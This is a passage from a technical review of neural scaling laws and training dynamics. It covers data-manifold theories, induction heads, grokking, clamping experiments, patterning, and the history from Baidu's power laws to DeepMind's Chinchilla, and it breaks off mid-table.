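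### Accounts that start from the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, explain scaling without referring to features. A photograph contains thousands of pixel values, but photographs of real things vary in far fewer ways, so they lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, with a smaller number of dimensions, d. Sharma and Kaplan suppose that a network divides this surface into about N small regions and fits a flat piece to the correct answer in each.

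If the regions have side s, covering the surface takes about s^(−d) of them. A flat piece deviates from a smooth curve by an amount proportional to s², so the squared error is proportional to s⁴, and the loss is proportional to N^(−4/d). On a surface with eight dimensions, halving the side of each region takes 256 times as many parameters and divides the loss by 16, so the exponent is 0.5.

The theory fit well when Sharma and Kaplan trained networks to imitate other networks with 2 to 19 inputs, and it also fit a set of small image classifiers. It fit language models much less well. Their exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the dimension measured in a GPT-2 model was at least 90. The theory permits this, because 4/d, where d is the dimension, is only a lower limit on the exponent, and a function with a simple structure can be easier to learn. But a limit that far below the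 observed exponent predicts little. An exponent of 0.35 would imply only about 11 dimensions, making the gap much wider.

The data-manifold account makes some use of the network's internals, since Sharma and Kaplan measured d from the distances between a trained network's internal states. But d is a single number for a whole dataset and doesn't identify any feature or component. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) extended the account from model size to the amount of data.

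A more recent paper, *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), predicts the data exponent for language from two statistics of the text. The first is how fast correlations between tokens weaken with distance, with the strongest correlation at a distance of n tokens proportional to n^(−β). The second is how fast the benefit of additional context diminishes, with the uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaching its floor as n^(−γ).

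A dataset of P tokens has random noise of about P^(−1/2), which hides any weaker correlation. A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/(2β)). The uncertainty that remains at that distance sets the excess loss, which is proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, the researchers measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88, which gives an exponent of 0.185. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, they got an exponent of 0.141. They then trained models from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the losses followed the predicted curves over most of the range they tested.

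This is the most precise success of these theories, but its scope is narrow. It applies when data is the bottleneck, and the experiments only covered contexts of up to a few tens of tokens. The researchers had to train models to estimate γ, though different architectures gave consistent values. They also assume that a network quickly learns to use whatever context the data reveals, which they expect to be false of shallow networks, so the architecture still matters even though it isn't in the formula.

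### How to tell the accounts apart

The size exponent alone is not enough to choose between these theories. The quantization model fits Chinchilla if α is set to 0.35, and the data-manifold account fits if d is set to 11. The superposition theory is less adjustable. Chinchilla's parameter count grows as width to the power 2.52, so a width exponent of 1 implies a parameter exponent of 0.40, which is fairly close to the measured value.

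Changing the data would be a better test. Researchers could train models of many sizes on two sets of artificial text, one in which the usefulness of the kth most often useful skill falls as 1/k^1.2 and one in which it falls as 1/k^1.4. According to the quantization model, the size exponent should double, from 0.2 to 0.4. Under strong superposition, the width exponent should stay near 1. Under the data-manifold account, the exponent should change only if the dimension of the data changes.

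Results from toy experiments are mixed. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the speed of learning followed the statistics of the data only without superposition. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses artificial data of adjustable complexity, such as walks on random graphs. Cagnetta and colleagues report that it found power-law losses even where the data had no explicit power law. The quantization model requires a power law in how often skills are useful, so given this result it cannot be the only explanation for scaling laws. It could still be the right one for language.

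To separate superposition from the data-manifold account, researchers need to change the network. They could compare models with equal numbers of parameters but different widths, and check whether the interference between features predicts the difference in loss. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recommends a test of this kind. The models would need unusual shapes, because Liu and Gore estimate that any width-to-depth ratio from about 20 to 180 raises the reducible loss by less than 5%.

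### Predicting the exponents in advance

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues wrote that no framework could robustly predict scaling exponents from the data and architecture across realistic settings. They regard such a prediction as the decisive test of a theory of scaling, and they cite work by Cagnetta and colleagues as recent progress towards it. They also observe that the exponents do not appear to be simple fractions.

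Two months later, Liu and Gore argued that they are simple fractions. They propose that

loss = A/τ^(1/3) + B/width + C/depth + floor

where τ is training time weighted by the step size. The width term comes from superposition. They attribute the depth term to layers that do similar work and average out one another's errors, and the time term to softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. At the best shape and the best division of compute, the formula gives exponents of 1/3 for parameters, 1/3 for data and 1/6 for compute. On this view, the data and the details of the architecture mainly change A, B and C.

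If Liu and Gore are right, the problem that Simon and colleagues describe is largely solved, at least for current language models. Some of the evidence is good. When Liu and Gore left the time exponent free for four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37, and both published data exponents for Chinchilla are near 1/3. However, in their main fits to width and depth, they fixed the exponents at the predicted values and adjusted only the coefficients. They also left out models with too little training, because they expect the formula to hold only for large, well-trained ones. They call the proposal a hypothesis that needs more verification.

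Other results are harder to reconcile with it. Dey and colleagues fitted a compute exponent of 0.074, less than half of 1/6, though the comparison is imperfect because a fitted exponent depends on the value of the floor in the formula. Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and observed data exponents well below 1/3. Liu and Gore suggest that such values belong to an earlier stage of training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens. That is plausible, but they don't say what determines which regime applies, so nobody can know in advance which exponent to expect. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review from May, notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, whereas Liu and Gore think they depend on neither. The review adds that no rigorous theory of scaling yet covers transformers, the architecture of nearly all language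 models.

The judgement of Simon and colleagues therefore still looks right. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, October 2026) describes first-principles explanations as limited even in simple settings. Its own theory closely matches measured curves on two collections of real text, but for a model that uses only the current token and represents it with fixed random numbers.

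### Consequences for the boundary

If the quantization model is right, a scaling law in effect counts a model's modules. Michaud and colleagues suggest that people could forecast a capability from how often the skill would help predict the training text, and that understanding a network would amount to listing its quanta. The fitted law would still fall outside the narrow and developmental definitions, because a count does not identify any module. An account of which modules form, and in what order, would explain the law and fall within the developmental definition.

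The superposition theory is less closely tied to particular parts of a model. It depends on the average overlap among all of the model's features, which can be measured without knowing what any feature does. Like neural collapse, this overlap is an aggregate fact about a network's internals, so it fits the description of learning mechanics better than the narrow definition, even though interpretability researchers developed the idea of superposition. Liu and colleagues also suggest that encouraging superposition could allow smaller models to match larger ones, although they did not train language models to test this.

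If the feature-based theories are wrong and scaling follows from the statistics of text, discoveries about a model's components would do little to explain the exponents. In that case, only the broad definition would include the law or its explanation. Developers could keep using the fitted law in any of these cases.

Some scaling laws directly describe a model's internal parts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) counts "Rosetta neurons", which have matching counterparts in other models. Their number grows as a power of model size, but more slowly than the total number of neurons, and untrained networks show no such pattern. This law has the same mathematical form as one for loss, but it counts identifiable parts of trained networks, so even the narrow definition could include it.

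## Experiments that look inside models during training

If the quantization model is right, a network learns a long series of separate skills while its loss falls smoothly. Examining the network's parts during training should then show some of these skills appearing. Researchers have looked for this by comparing the network's internals with its loss at saved checkpoints. A few have also interfered with training, which gives better evidence about causes.

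### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model gains from earlier text, by comparing the loss on the 50th token of a passage with the loss on the 500th. A model that uses context well should predict the later token better. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Within a short window the gap grew to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of the run. Because the loss is −ln p, a gap of 0.4 means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th.

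In the larger models, the window ran from about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads and the bump in the loss curve appeared in the same window. The bump is a stretch where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. One-layer models showed none of these changes. An induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model cannot form one.

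The changes in individual predictions are also what we would expect if the models had just learned to copy from earlier text. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for the opening of a Harry Potter book before and after the window. The models got better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which recurs in the passage. They got worse at predicting the first appearance of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

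The researchers gave six lines of evidence that induction heads supply most of a model's in-context learning:

| Evidence | Kind | Models it mainly covers |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and in-context learning appear in the same window. | Correlational | All sizes with more than one layer |
| A change of architecture moves both together. | Interventional | One and two layers |
| Disabling the heads removes much of the in-context learning. | Causal | Small |
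| Some induction heads also translate or match abstract patterns. | Examples | 13 billion parameters |
| The weights show how the heads work. | Mechanistic | Small |
| Large models show the same signs as small ones. | Analogy | Large |

Only the change of architecture and the disabling of heads test causes directly. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a "key" at each earlier position. Olsson and colleagues let each head blend neighbouring keys:

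new key at position j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

Here s is a number between 0 and 1 that training sets for each head. This change let a single head find a token that had followed an earlier copy of the current token, without help from another layer. One-layer models with the change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than usual. Disabling heads gave even stronger evidence, showing that almost all of the in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads.

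The researchers had no complete set of such tests for their larger models. They also had only about 15 checkpoints of each, compared with 200 for the small ones, so two events that seem simultaneous could have happened at different points in training. They suggest another explanation for the coincidence, which is that the window may be when a model first learns to combine heads in different layers. That would make induction heads possible, along with other mechanisms that use context.

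The formation of induction heads links interpretability more closely to learning dynamics than to scaling laws. After the window in which the heads form, the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens is about 0.4 in every model, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens of a passage. The formation of induction heads therefore explains a feature that the loss curves share, but it does little to explain why larger models reach a lower loss, the trend that scaling laws describe.

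### Clamping parts of a model as it trains

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) investigated why the change is so sudden. They trained a two-layer model on a simple task. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the model could succeed only by copying from the current sequence. For a long time it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped abruptly, induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

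To find the cause of the sudden drop in loss, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They fixed chosen signals inside the model at the values a working circuit would produce, throughout training, and let everything else learn as usual. If the loss still drops suddenly, the cause must be among the parts that are still learning.

They explain the reasoning with a toy model, which in its simplest form has three numbers, a, b and c, whose product should equal 1. If the loss is ½(1 − abc)², gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to bc(1 − abc). When all three numbers start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01, so the loss hardly moves at first. It then falls quickly as the numbers grow and speed up one another's growth. Clamping b and c at 1 raises the initial rate for a to 0.9, and a approaches 1 smoothly, with no plateau. A sudden drop can thus come from several parts that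 are useless without one another, even if each would learn smoothly once the others were in place.

Singh and colleagues applied clamping to a version of their model with a single induction head. The drop in loss took about 200,000 training steps without clamping and about 75,000 when they supplied a working first layer. When they supplied everything except the copying of the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the start. They concluded that three things have to develop together: a record at each position of the token before it, a match between the current token and those records, and the copying of the right label. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that copying was easy.

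The method also explained why some changes to the data delayed the drop. Adding more kinds of character slowed the matching but not the copying, while adding more labels slowed the copying but not the matching. The timing of the drop therefore depends on the content of the data as well as on batch size and passage length, the two quantities in Aoyama and colleagues' formula.

One of their results shows that disabling heads one at a time can be misleading. Removing the strongest of the eight heads in the model's second layer lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. The other seven together could reach 98% without it, but it could also reach 98% with the other seven switched off. A researcher who had only removed heads one at a time might have concluded that none of them mattered much.

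Other work suggests that the importance of induction heads can fade. Biderman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singh and others, in which in-context learning could be limited to an early stage of training. They also cite Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that language models rely less on induction heads for a task as they memorise it in their weights. Olsson and colleagues themselves thought their case was stronger for the moment of the bump than for the end of training. The link between induction heads and the bump has held up well, but it is much less certain how much the heads contribute to the abilities of a large, fully trained model.

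### Grokking and measures of progress

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies it in small transformers that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Typically, the training loss falls early, but the loss on unseen sums stays high for a long time and then drops sharply.

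The researchers worked out the finished network's algorithm in full. It converts each number into an angle and adds by rotating. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network can calculate the combined angle from the separate ones with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

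Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it was present at earlier checkpoints. It had grown gradually during the plateau, although the test loss did not show this. They divide training into memorization, circuit formation, and a cleanup in which the memorized answers disappear. The model improves sharply on new sums during the cleanup, after the circuit has formed.

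This is strong evidence that a sudden change in behaviour can have a gradual internal cause, but such a measure is hard to use as a warning. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers typically derive it from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Nobody can do that for an ability whose mechanism is still unknown. Singh and colleagues add that tracking a measure over time gives only correlations, and they doubt that tracking could have revealed the parts they found by clamping.

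Later work used an account of a network's internal circuits to predict what would happen in training. According to Barez and colleagues, Varma and others (2023) explained grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one, which differ in efficiency under weight decay. From this they predicted two new effects, that a network could lose its ability to generalize after gaining it and that a network could generalize late and only partly. They then observed both.

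Controlling grokking doesn't require that much knowledge, however. Barez and colleagues also cite Liu and others (2023), who could produce or eliminate grokking by changing the overall size of the parameters at the start of training. An engineer could use this result to avoid the plateau without knowing anything about angles.

### Attention and grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), Chen and colleagues shifted the timing of an internal change to see whether the timing of an ability would shift too. They studied masked language models, which predict hidden words within a text instead of the next word. During training, some of the attention in these models comes to follow grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its object. They tracked how well attention matched these links. The score rose abruptly and then levelled off while the loss kept falling steeply. The models'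 grammatical ability rose abruptly after that.

Chen and colleagues found that their transitions remained when they used continuous measures without a threshold. This is evidence against the objection that such jumps come from the way researchers score a model. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes how a test that gives credit only for a fully correct answer can make steady improvement look sudden.

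The order of the two jumps doesn't show that one caused the other, so the researchers changed when the grammatical attention formed. Biderman and colleagues report that this confirmed its role in bringing about the later gain in grammar. The intervention was less exact than clamping. Singh and colleagues describe such work as mainly adding a term to the loss, which changes what the whole model is learning, whereas clamping fixes particular signals. The result is still better evidence than a comparison of checkpoints, and the change in training produced a predictable change in ability.

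### Circuits whose parts change places

A circuit that forms early in training may not last. Tigges and colleagues followed circuits in the Pythia models through all 300 billion tokens of training, far longer than earlier studies of this kind. In one task, the models had to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Models do this partly with name-mover heads, which attend to the right name and copy it. In models of different sizes, these heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, as the models learned the task or just before.

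Individual attention heads were less stable than the abilities they supported. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function as another head gained it. Performance on the tasks hardly changed, because other heads took over.

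The researchers then checked whether the algorithm had also changed. They identified the steps of the name circuit at the end of training and measured how much of the model's performance depended on each step at earlier checkpoints. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that directly choose the name. No score shifted dramatically when heads swapped roles. An account of the algorithm in a finished model therefore probably applies to much of its training, but a list of the heads involved may not. Biderman and colleagues conclude that naming a particular component is often the wrong level of description.

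Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that this result has limits. All the models came from one family, and the tasks were easy enough for small models to solve. Harder tasks could allow several different algorithms.

They also see support for the quantization model in the finding that models of different sizes learn the same things after similar amounts of text. The Pythia models all trained on the same data, so each skill was equally useful to all of them. The finding fits the theory but is a weak test of it, because it doesn't show whether skills come in discrete units or follow a power law. The theory also doesn't obviously explain why the largest models learned the name task more slowly than some smaller ones. Models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned it fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned it at about the pace of Pythia-160M.

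### Separate breakthroughs in a smooth loss curve

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for events that resemble the induction bump but are too small to show in the total loss. Averaging conceals these events in two ways. Different tokens may improve at different times, so they gave each token its own loss curve. A single token may also depend on several skills that the model acquires separately, so they split each token's curve according to the direction in which the parameters were moving.

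They chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply at various checkpoints, and discarded those along which the loss did not fall on average. For each token and each direction, the change in loss between two checkpoints is approximately

(slope of the token's loss in that direction) × (distance the parameters moved in that direction)

plus a correction for curvature. If the slope is 2 and the parameters move by −0.01, the direction accounts for a fall of 0.02. Adding up these contributions gives a separate curve for each direction. The researchers then grouped tokens with similar curves, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

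They tested the method on a three-layer model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. They wanted to recover the skill of carrying a 1 from one column to the next. When they grouped tokens by ordinary loss curves, the best group was only 51% carries, so the grouping didn't reveal the skill. With their method, the best group was 97% carries. An older method that assigns changes in loss to individual parameters reached 79%.

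They also trained a model with 40 million parameters on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group of tokens with a simple grammatical description. In one group, the model was predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

These results make it plausible that a smooth curve contains many distinct events, but they are weaker evidence that the events are sudden. In the addition model, 36% of the groups had a "hidden breakthrough", which the researchers define by the average time at which the tokens' curves accelerate most. Every curve, even a gradual one, has such a point. The statistic therefore shows that some learning came after the total loss had flattened, but not how abrupt that learning was, which is visible only in the shapes of the curves. The 97% figure is also for the best group only, and the researchers chose the final labels for the English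 groups partly by hand.

The results fit Michaud and colleagues' explanation of why predictions of most tokens improve gradually, but they don't establish that each skill has its own module. The directions involve all the parameters, and the researchers accept that one direction could mix several concepts. Calculating the curvature also takes a lot of compute, and plotting the curves requires checkpoints closer together than most developers of large models keep.

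### Patterning: from reading structure to shaping it

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) ask what data would make a model form a given structure, reversing the usual interpretability question of what structure a model formed from its data. They answer their question with the same measurements they use to study finished models.

Training ends at one set of parameters, but many nearby sets do almost as well. Wang and Murfet give each nearby set a probability proportional to e^(−nβL), where L is its loss, n is the number of examples and β is a constant, so sets with lower loss are more likely. They sample from these sets by adding random noise to gradient descent. To study one attention head, they hold all the other parameters fixed and calculate φ, the rise in loss as the head varies. The average of φ indicates how far the head's parameters can vary without raising the loss much.

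A susceptibility is the rate at which this average changes when the training data shift slightly towards a particular token in a particular context. If ℓ is the loss on that token, moving a small fraction h of the data to it changes the total loss from L to L + h(ℓ − L). Putting the new loss into the probabilities and differentiating gives, after division by nβ,

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where Cov is the covariance across the sampled sets of parameters. If varying the head affects this token exactly as much as it affects the average token, the susceptibility is zero. A researcher can estimate χ from samples around an existing model, without retraining it on the altered data.

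The susceptibilities of every head to every token form a matrix, also written χ. For a small change in the data, dh, the resulting change in the heads' averages is

dμ = χ dh

To get a desired change dμ, Wang and Murfet solve the equation backwards:

dh = χ† dμ

χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. Suppose a single average responds with strength 3 to one type of text and strength 1 to another. To raise it by 1, the formula adds 0.3 of the first type and 0.1 of the second, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. Other mixtures would work, but this one has the smallest sum of squares.

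#### Speeding up and suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. Earlier work had found the main patterns of variation in the model's susceptibilities. The second pattern separates repeated word pairs from other text, and the induction circuit from the other heads. It accounts for only about 2% of the variation, but the formula implies that reweighting tokens along this pattern is the best way to change the circuit.

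The researchers multiplied the loss on the most strongly affected tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four new models with each setting. With a multiplier of 0, the models formed almost no induction heads. With 2 or 4, the heads formed earlier and were stronger. Models trained with the ordinary multiplier of 1 usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained with a multiplier of 4 often had three.

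The experiment shows that a measurement of a trained model's internals can identify the data that produces a circuit. This is a rather easy case, though, because a model is unlikely to learn to copy if its training doesn't reward predicting repeated text, and researchers already knew what induction heads respond to. None of the four settings used a simple rule to pick out repeated word pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the susceptibilities added to existing knowledge.

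#### Choosing between two algorithms

In the other experiment, a model learned to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, as "(())" is and "))((" is not. The training data left out strings like "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. The model could therefore be right on every training example either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing the model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because a model that only counts accepts them.

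Wang and Murfet compare the two solutions using the local learning coefficient, λ. It describes the region of parameter settings near a solution where the loss is within a small amount ε of the solution's own. Halving ε shrinks the volume of this region by a factor of about 2^λ. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that many changes to its parameters hardly affect the loss. If two solutions have equal loss, the theory predicts that the one with the lower λ is more likely, by odds that grow roughly as n raised to the difference between the two values. Raising λ for an unwanted solution should therefore make models less likely to learn it.

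The researchers measured how strongly 1,024 training strings affected λ in models that had learned each rule. The strings that made nesting look most complex were almost nested, with two extra closing brackets at the end, such as "(())))". For counting, the most extreme strings were correctly nested but had no clear pattern, so the researchers chose incorrect strings that were nearly as extreme and easier to describe. These were "almost-equal" strings, whose numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two. The researchers generated more almost-nested and almost-equal strings, mixed each kind into a separate copy of the data, and trained 100 models on each version.

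On the original data, the models' average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%, because most had learned to count. When extra almost-nested strings made up about 18% of the data, average accuracy fell to 0.4%, and all 100 models counted. With extra almost-equal strings, average accuracy rose to 50%. Both rules give the same answer for every added string, so the new examples changed which rule training tended to find without providing evidence of which rule was right.

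The almost-equal strings were expected to raise λ for counting, but they lowered it for both solutions, and most for nesting. The models still moved in the intended direction, though not through the predicted change in λ. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for an equation that assumes tiny changes. The theory also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the probabilities do, and they call this assumption a hypothesis.

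#### Patterning and the boundary

Patterning makes it difficult to separate understanding a model from understanding how to train it, because it uses the same matrix for both. The induction experiment fits the developmental definition well, since it concerns identifiable heads and how they form. The bracket experiment fits less well. It used a single number for each whole model and never identified the parts that count or check nesting, so its level of detail is closer to that of learning mechanics. Yet it let the researchers control which algorithm a model learned, which is the sort of thing interpretability researchers want to know.

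Wang and Murfet hope to use the method for safety, for example to make it harder for training to find solutions that exploit flaws in the reward. They present these as future uses. The equation does not restrict the target, so a developer could equally choose a structure that improves performance.

### Control over training and the cost of training

An experiment can show that an internal structure affects training without making training more efficient. Induction heads are useful, but the induction models with earlier and stronger heads had a slightly higher loss on ordinary text than the models with normal weighting, presumably because the altered weighting took emphasis away from everything else.

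The measurements also took a lot of computation. Wang and Murfet estimate that training the small language model took about 15 million forward passes, each of which runs the model on one sample. The susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. They expect this ratio to fall as models get larger, because the compute needed for compute-optimal training grows with the square of a model's size, while the compute needed to study one checkpoint grows only in proportion to it. But this comparison keeps the amount of text fixed. The induction experiment needed a value for each token in the training set, and larger models train on more tokens, so the compute it needs would grow about as fast as that for training. Wang and Murfet propose training a separate model to predict the susceptibilities, which might avoid the problem.

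Other researchers suggest more practical uses. Singh and colleagues note that the parts of an induction circuit learn much faster when isolated, so developers might be able to judge the effect of a change in the data without a full training run. They also suspect that a large vocabulary delays induction heads by making copying harder. Kangaslahti and colleagues think their groups of tokens could help in choosing data or scheduling the step size. These ideas are reasonable, but they come from work on tiny models or artificial tasks, and none of these studies tested whether the ideas save compute.

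To show that such knowledge reduces the compute needed to train a frontier model, researchers would have to compare complete training runs. A run that used the knowledge would need to match the loss or capabilities of a well-tuned ordinary run with less compute, including the compute spent on the analysis. The advantage would also have to persist as models grow. The clamping and patterning experiments were not designed to test this, and their models are thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

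## How compute-optimal scaling was found and what it changed

Scaling laws have come closer than induction heads to passing such a test. In 2022 DeepMind compared two large language models trained with about the same amount of compute. It had used a scaling law to choose the size of the newer model, which was a quarter as large as the older one and did better on nearly every benchmark. The result followed five years of work at Baidu, MIT, OpenAI and DeepMind. An error in that work influenced the size of some of the largest models of the time.

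### Predictable error at Baidu and MIT

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese internet company Baidu measured how a model's error falls as its training data grows. They took random samples of large datasets, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each sample. They did this for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, using about 50 years of processor time in all.

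In all four areas, the error followed a power law once a model had enough data to do better than guessing. The measured exponents were generally between 0.07 and 0.35, smaller than the 0.5 or 1 that earlier theory had mostly predicted. For models that predict the next word, the exponent was 0.066, so ten times as much data lowered the loss by only 14%. Two quite different architectures had almost the same exponent. A better design lowered the error at every dataset size without increasing the exponent.

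Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. Most of them were at MIT. They proposed that

error = a/n^α + b/m^β + c

where n is the amount of data, m is the number of parameters and c is the error that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. They added a correction for models and datasets so small that the predictions are mere guesses. They then tried to predict the results of large runs from small ones. On one set of images and one of text, they used models with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and an eighth of the data, and their predictions for larger runs had an average error below 5%.

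These two studies help in judging how much sooner developers had scaling laws because of OpenAI's later work. A power law in data had been published by 2017, and a joint formula for data and model size by 2019. OpenAI's researchers described the Baidu work as perhaps the closest to their own, and noted that a paper by Rosenfeld and others with similar predictions had appeared after they finished their own work. Without OpenAI, somebody would probably have found the basic regularity within a year or two.

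Neither study worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and data, although the Baidu group suggested using its curves to estimate the compute needed for a given accuracy. The groups were also not fully independent. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 speech recognition study, co-written by Dario Amodei, that had already found a power law in data. Amodei later guided the OpenAI project.

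### OpenAI's advice to build larger models

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to transformers and to compute. The OpenAI researchers trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The parameter counts exclude embeddings, the parameters that turn tokens into lists of numbers.

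When only one resource limited a model, its loss was proportional to

- N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters,
- D^−0.095, where D is the number of training tokens, or
- C^−0.050, where C is the amount of compute, divided in the best way.

Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. The shape of the network hardly mattered, as a model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

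Kaplan and colleagues then asked how to spend a growing compute budget, C. They found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data only as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about 5.4 times larger and train it on about 1.9 times as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They advised training very large models and stopping when the loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. They estimated that this takes 65% less compute than reaching the same loss with a smaller model trained almost to its own final level.

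They acknowledged that they had no solid theory for any of the laws and might have failed to tune some important settings. They also noticed that their laws contradicted one another. If data grows as slowly as they recommended, the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and concluded that the laws had to fail by that point.

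Developers followed the advice anyway. It influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024). GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens. The largest of these models, Megatron-Turing NLG, had 530 billion parameters and trained on half a token per parameter.

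### The best division of compute

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind got a different answer to the same question in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated the best division of compute between model size and data in three ways. The first was to train models of many sizes for four different lengths of time and find which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. The second was to fix nine compute budgets and train models of many sizes on each. At each budget, a middle size had the lowest loss, because a small model cannot make full use of its data and a large one gets too little. The third was to fit a formula to all the results. The first two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for the growth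 of the best model size with compute, and the third gave 0.46. Model size and data should therefore grow at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should increase each about 3.2 times.

The formula has the same three terms as the one from MIT:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by limited training.

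Compute connects N and D. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, and calculating the gradient takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

C = 6ND

With a fixed budget, D equals C/(6N). Putting this into the formula gives

loss = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

Increasing N shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. The loss is lowest where these effects cancel, which means that its derivative with respect to N is zero. Working this out gives the condition

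αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, the benefit of 1% more parameters exactly offsets the harm of 1% less data. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, N and D both grow as the square root of compute.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) corrected slight errors in DeepMind's published constants, giving E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these values, G is about 0.12. Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's compute at 5.76 × 10²³ operations, so C/6 is 9.6 × 10²². The best model for this budget has about 72 billion parameters, which makes Gopher almost four times too large, and is trained on about 1.3 trillion tokens, or 18 per parameter.

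### Gopher and Chinchilla

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. In the table, the losses come from the corrected formula, and the test scores are the percentages of correct answers that DeepMind measured.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
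| Calculated loss due to limited size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Calculated loss due to limited training | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Calculated loss above the floor | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench (62 varied tasks) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h (reading comprehension) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 81.8% | 81.8% |

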